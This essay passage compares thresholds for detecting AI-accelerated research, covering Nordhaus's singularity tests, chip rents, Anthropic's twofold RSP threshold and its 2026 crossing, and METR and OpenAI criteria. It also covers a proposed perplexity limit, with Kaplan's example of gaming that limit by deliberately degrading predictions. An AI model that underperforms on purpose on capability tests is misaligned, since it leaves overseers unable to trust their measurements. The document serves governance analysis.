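The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He used "economic singularity" to mean a point after which growth accelerates sharply because computers and software improve faster and faster.

Much depends on how easily capital, including computers, can replace labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

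capital's share of income / labour's share = constant × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ),

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and capital per worker rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to 87%, and the economy can keep growing by adding machines. If σ is two-thirds, the share falls to 6%, because labour has become the bottleneck and more machines add little.

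Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether the economy was moving towards the first outcome. Two were met, because capital's share of income was rising and so was the share of capital made up of computers and software. Productivity growth should have sped up but had not. Both rising trends were so slow that extending them put a singularity no earlier than about 2100. For instance, a capital share that starts at 40% and rises by half a percentage point a year takes a century to reach 90%.

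These tests could give earlier warning than Christiano's because they measure the mechanism as well as the result. The dates are less reliable than the tests because they are extrapolated from each trend's present pace, which a singularity would change. Nordhaus's data also predate the current AI boom, so the verdict is weak evidence about 2026. Capital's share can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

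### Why output may lag behind the machines

Output could also fail to reflect a transition that was well under way. Factory owners took decades to reorganise their buildings around electric motors, and firms that use AI have to change contracts, software and habits. Wages also affect the timing, because an AI system that costs $30 an hour will replace lawyers before cleaners. If the lawyers then take less productive jobs, part of the gain in output disappears.

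Tasks that AI cannot do hold output back further. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs become free and everything else stays the same, output can rise by only about 5%, because 1/0.95 is 1.053. That limit holds even if AI is a thousand times better than people at those tasks.

Official statistics miss some gains. They record what people pay, so if a free chatbot replaces a $200 consultation, measured output can fall even though the client is no worse off. Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more serious problem in 2020. He argued that output was a poor guide to AI because people could lose the ability to influence the outcome before growth picked up.

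Prices may respond sooner. In a spring 2026 article, Todd noted that an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, or 20 cents an hour for each. If AI could do the job of a remote office worker, companies would bid for chips until the rent approached what the work was worth, perhaps $50 an hour. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year, but had just risen by 30% in four months. If the line were drawn at some fraction of office wages, anyone could quickly see when rents crossed it. But a chip shortage or speculation would also push rents up, so the crossing could be a false alarm.

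### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Criteria based on the speed of research test for the feedback loop itself. Anthropic has had such a criterion since October 2024 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The original wording, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, used effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. If a developer doubles the computing power and halves the amount needed for a given result, effective compute grows fourfold. AI would cross the line if the effective compute of the world's best model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the line was 35², or roughly 1,200-fold.

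Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, instead set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the progress of AI. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated, on average, that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their productivity fourfold, but that the company thought even this would less than double the overall pace of progress. AI had therefore passed the threshold that spring if it referred to researchers' productivity, but not if it referred to AI progress.

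Under the version in force since July, a doubling means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the other conditions. Anthropic must compare its pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. A model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

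The choice of baseline can shift the date by years. Suppose an index rose by 8 points a year until 2024, by 15 a year for the next two years, and then by 28. The latest pace is 3.5 times the first baseline but only 1.9 times the second, so it passes a threshold of two only against the first. That threshold is exact, but the words "plausibly", "substantial" and "likely" are as vague as "heap".

### What happened when the threshold came close

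In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators.

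METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Nobody can measure research speed finely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

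Zinner traced the wording of Anthropic's prospectus through three versions as the company prepared to sell shares. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and its expectations for later models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the judgement concerned a single model and the announcement concerned the direction of the company's research.

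Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, had concluded a few days earlier that AI had already crossed the line. She relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

A company can act sooner if its threshold counts forecasts as well as test scores. Test scores reflect research that finished months earlier, so a company that waits for them will act after the acceleration has begun. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it redacted the forecasts that METR had seen.

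The consequences of reaching the threshold were modest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that reaching it commits Anthropic to pursue goals in its published safety roadmap, but not to halt. These goals include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

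Larger steps came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will also delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presented these delays as first steps towards the proposed laws, not as something the threshold required. The response was therefore only loosely connected to the alarm, which weakens the policy as an example of an if-then commitment.

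### Threefold and fivefold thresholds

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* used a higher line. METR asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outperform people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

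The pilot also exposed a problem with effective compute. To say how much extra computing power an old method would need to match a new model, someone has to decide when two very different models perform equally well. METR left this to an imagined panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. Such a panel could in principle reach a verdict, but two panels might well disagree. Some participants also seemed to interpret the question differently, even with a detailed definition.

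OpenAI's line is higher still. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, sets a "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model would reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. The faster pace would have to last several months.

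OpenAI attached a stronger consequence than Anthropic did, a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the requirement that the pace should last makes this part of the test slow. The amount of progress that passes before an alarm sounds, measured at the old pace, is

speed-up × delay.

If progress is five times faster than before, the three months spent confirming the acceleration will bring as much progress as fifteen months did at the old pace. The other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, might give earlier warning, but OpenAI would first have to decide what counts as one.

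### A limit set by perplexity

According to The Next Web, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

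Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It is one number, it usually falls smoothly during training, and testers can compute it before the model becomes a product. It doesn't hit the ceiling that makes exam scores useless after a year or two. An inspector with access to a model and a secret sample of text could check the figure in an afternoon.

However, the number is not a useful marker of human level. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at guessing the next token than even small GPT-3 models. By this measure AI overtook people years ago, so the laboratories would have to choose each limit on other grounds. They would also need a common unit. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text, each with a total loss of 800, but one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their perplexities are e^0.8 and e^0.64, or about 2.2 and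 1.9, although they predict the text equally well. Measuring the loss per character would solve this.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, the pretraining losses of GPT-4o and o3 do not show the gap in ability between them. Perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, which is also why METR had rejected it in its 2025 pilot.

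Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. A limit would give developers a reason to do badly on a test they would normally want to do well on. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, for a perplexity of 2. Its developer could average every prediction with a guess that gives 100,000 possible tokens equal probability. The correct token's probability would fall to about 25% and the perplexity would rise to about 4, but the ranking of the tokens would stay the same, so a program that always picks the top one would write the same text. An inspector with full access could detect a trick this crude. Kaplan expected the limits to push laboratories to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would be harder to object to because it breaks no rule.

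### Comparing the criteria

| Criterion | Clarity | Delay | Resistance to gaming | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's output doublings | High | Long | High | Anyone with national accounts |
| Nordhaus's tests | Fairly high, but the causes are disputed | Medium to long | High | Economists |
| Chip rents against wages | High once someone sets the fraction | Short | Fairly high | Anyone who follows prices |
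| Anthropic's twofold pace | Exact number, vague conditions | Short if expectations count | Low, since the company judges itself | Anthropic, and evaluators it admits |
| METR's threefold effective compute | Depends on an expert panel | Up to two years | Medium | A panel with access to the models |
| OpenAI's fivefold pace | Fairly high, except for "generational" | Several months | Low to medium | OpenAI, and evaluators it admits |
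| Perplexity limit | High once everyone uses the same text | Short | Low | Inspectors with access to the models |

The criteria that outsiders can check tend to respond late, because the early ones depend on information inside companies. Chip rents are the main exception, but they are the least direct measure of what the observer wants to know. Other early measures are indirect too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

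Outside evaluators can narrow the gap between early and public evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The staff survey was too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A company is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake when it reviews its own work. But METR could not publish most of the evidence behind its November estimate. Mowshowitz supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that at least someone with public authority could read the full report.

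### False alarms and late alarms

Where to put the line also depends on which mistake would be worse. Let p be the probability that a dangerous acceleration has begun, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L the loss from failing to respond to a real one. Responding is worth it when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose that missing a real acceleration would do 100 units of harm, an unnecessary two-week wait would do 1, and an unnecessary year-long halt would do 50. The wait is then worthwhile if the probability of a real acceleration is at least about 1%, while the halt requires a probability of at least 33%. METR said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's threshold, which would be more than enough to justify the wait but might not justify the halt.

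False alarms also lead people to stop responding to warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but critics have used it to dismiss later warnings. Amodei gives weightier reasons against stopping AI development altogether, including the delay to medical benefits and the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

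A late alarm does more harm as progress speeds up. A six-month delay lets through a year's worth of progress at the old pace if the pace has doubled, and two and a half years' worth if it is five times as fast. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology will set L low and want strong proof, while someone who thinks people could permanently lose control will set it very high and accept many false alarms. Better measurements of p will not settle that disagreement, but the two could still agree on several lines, with minor precautions at the first and a halt only at the last.
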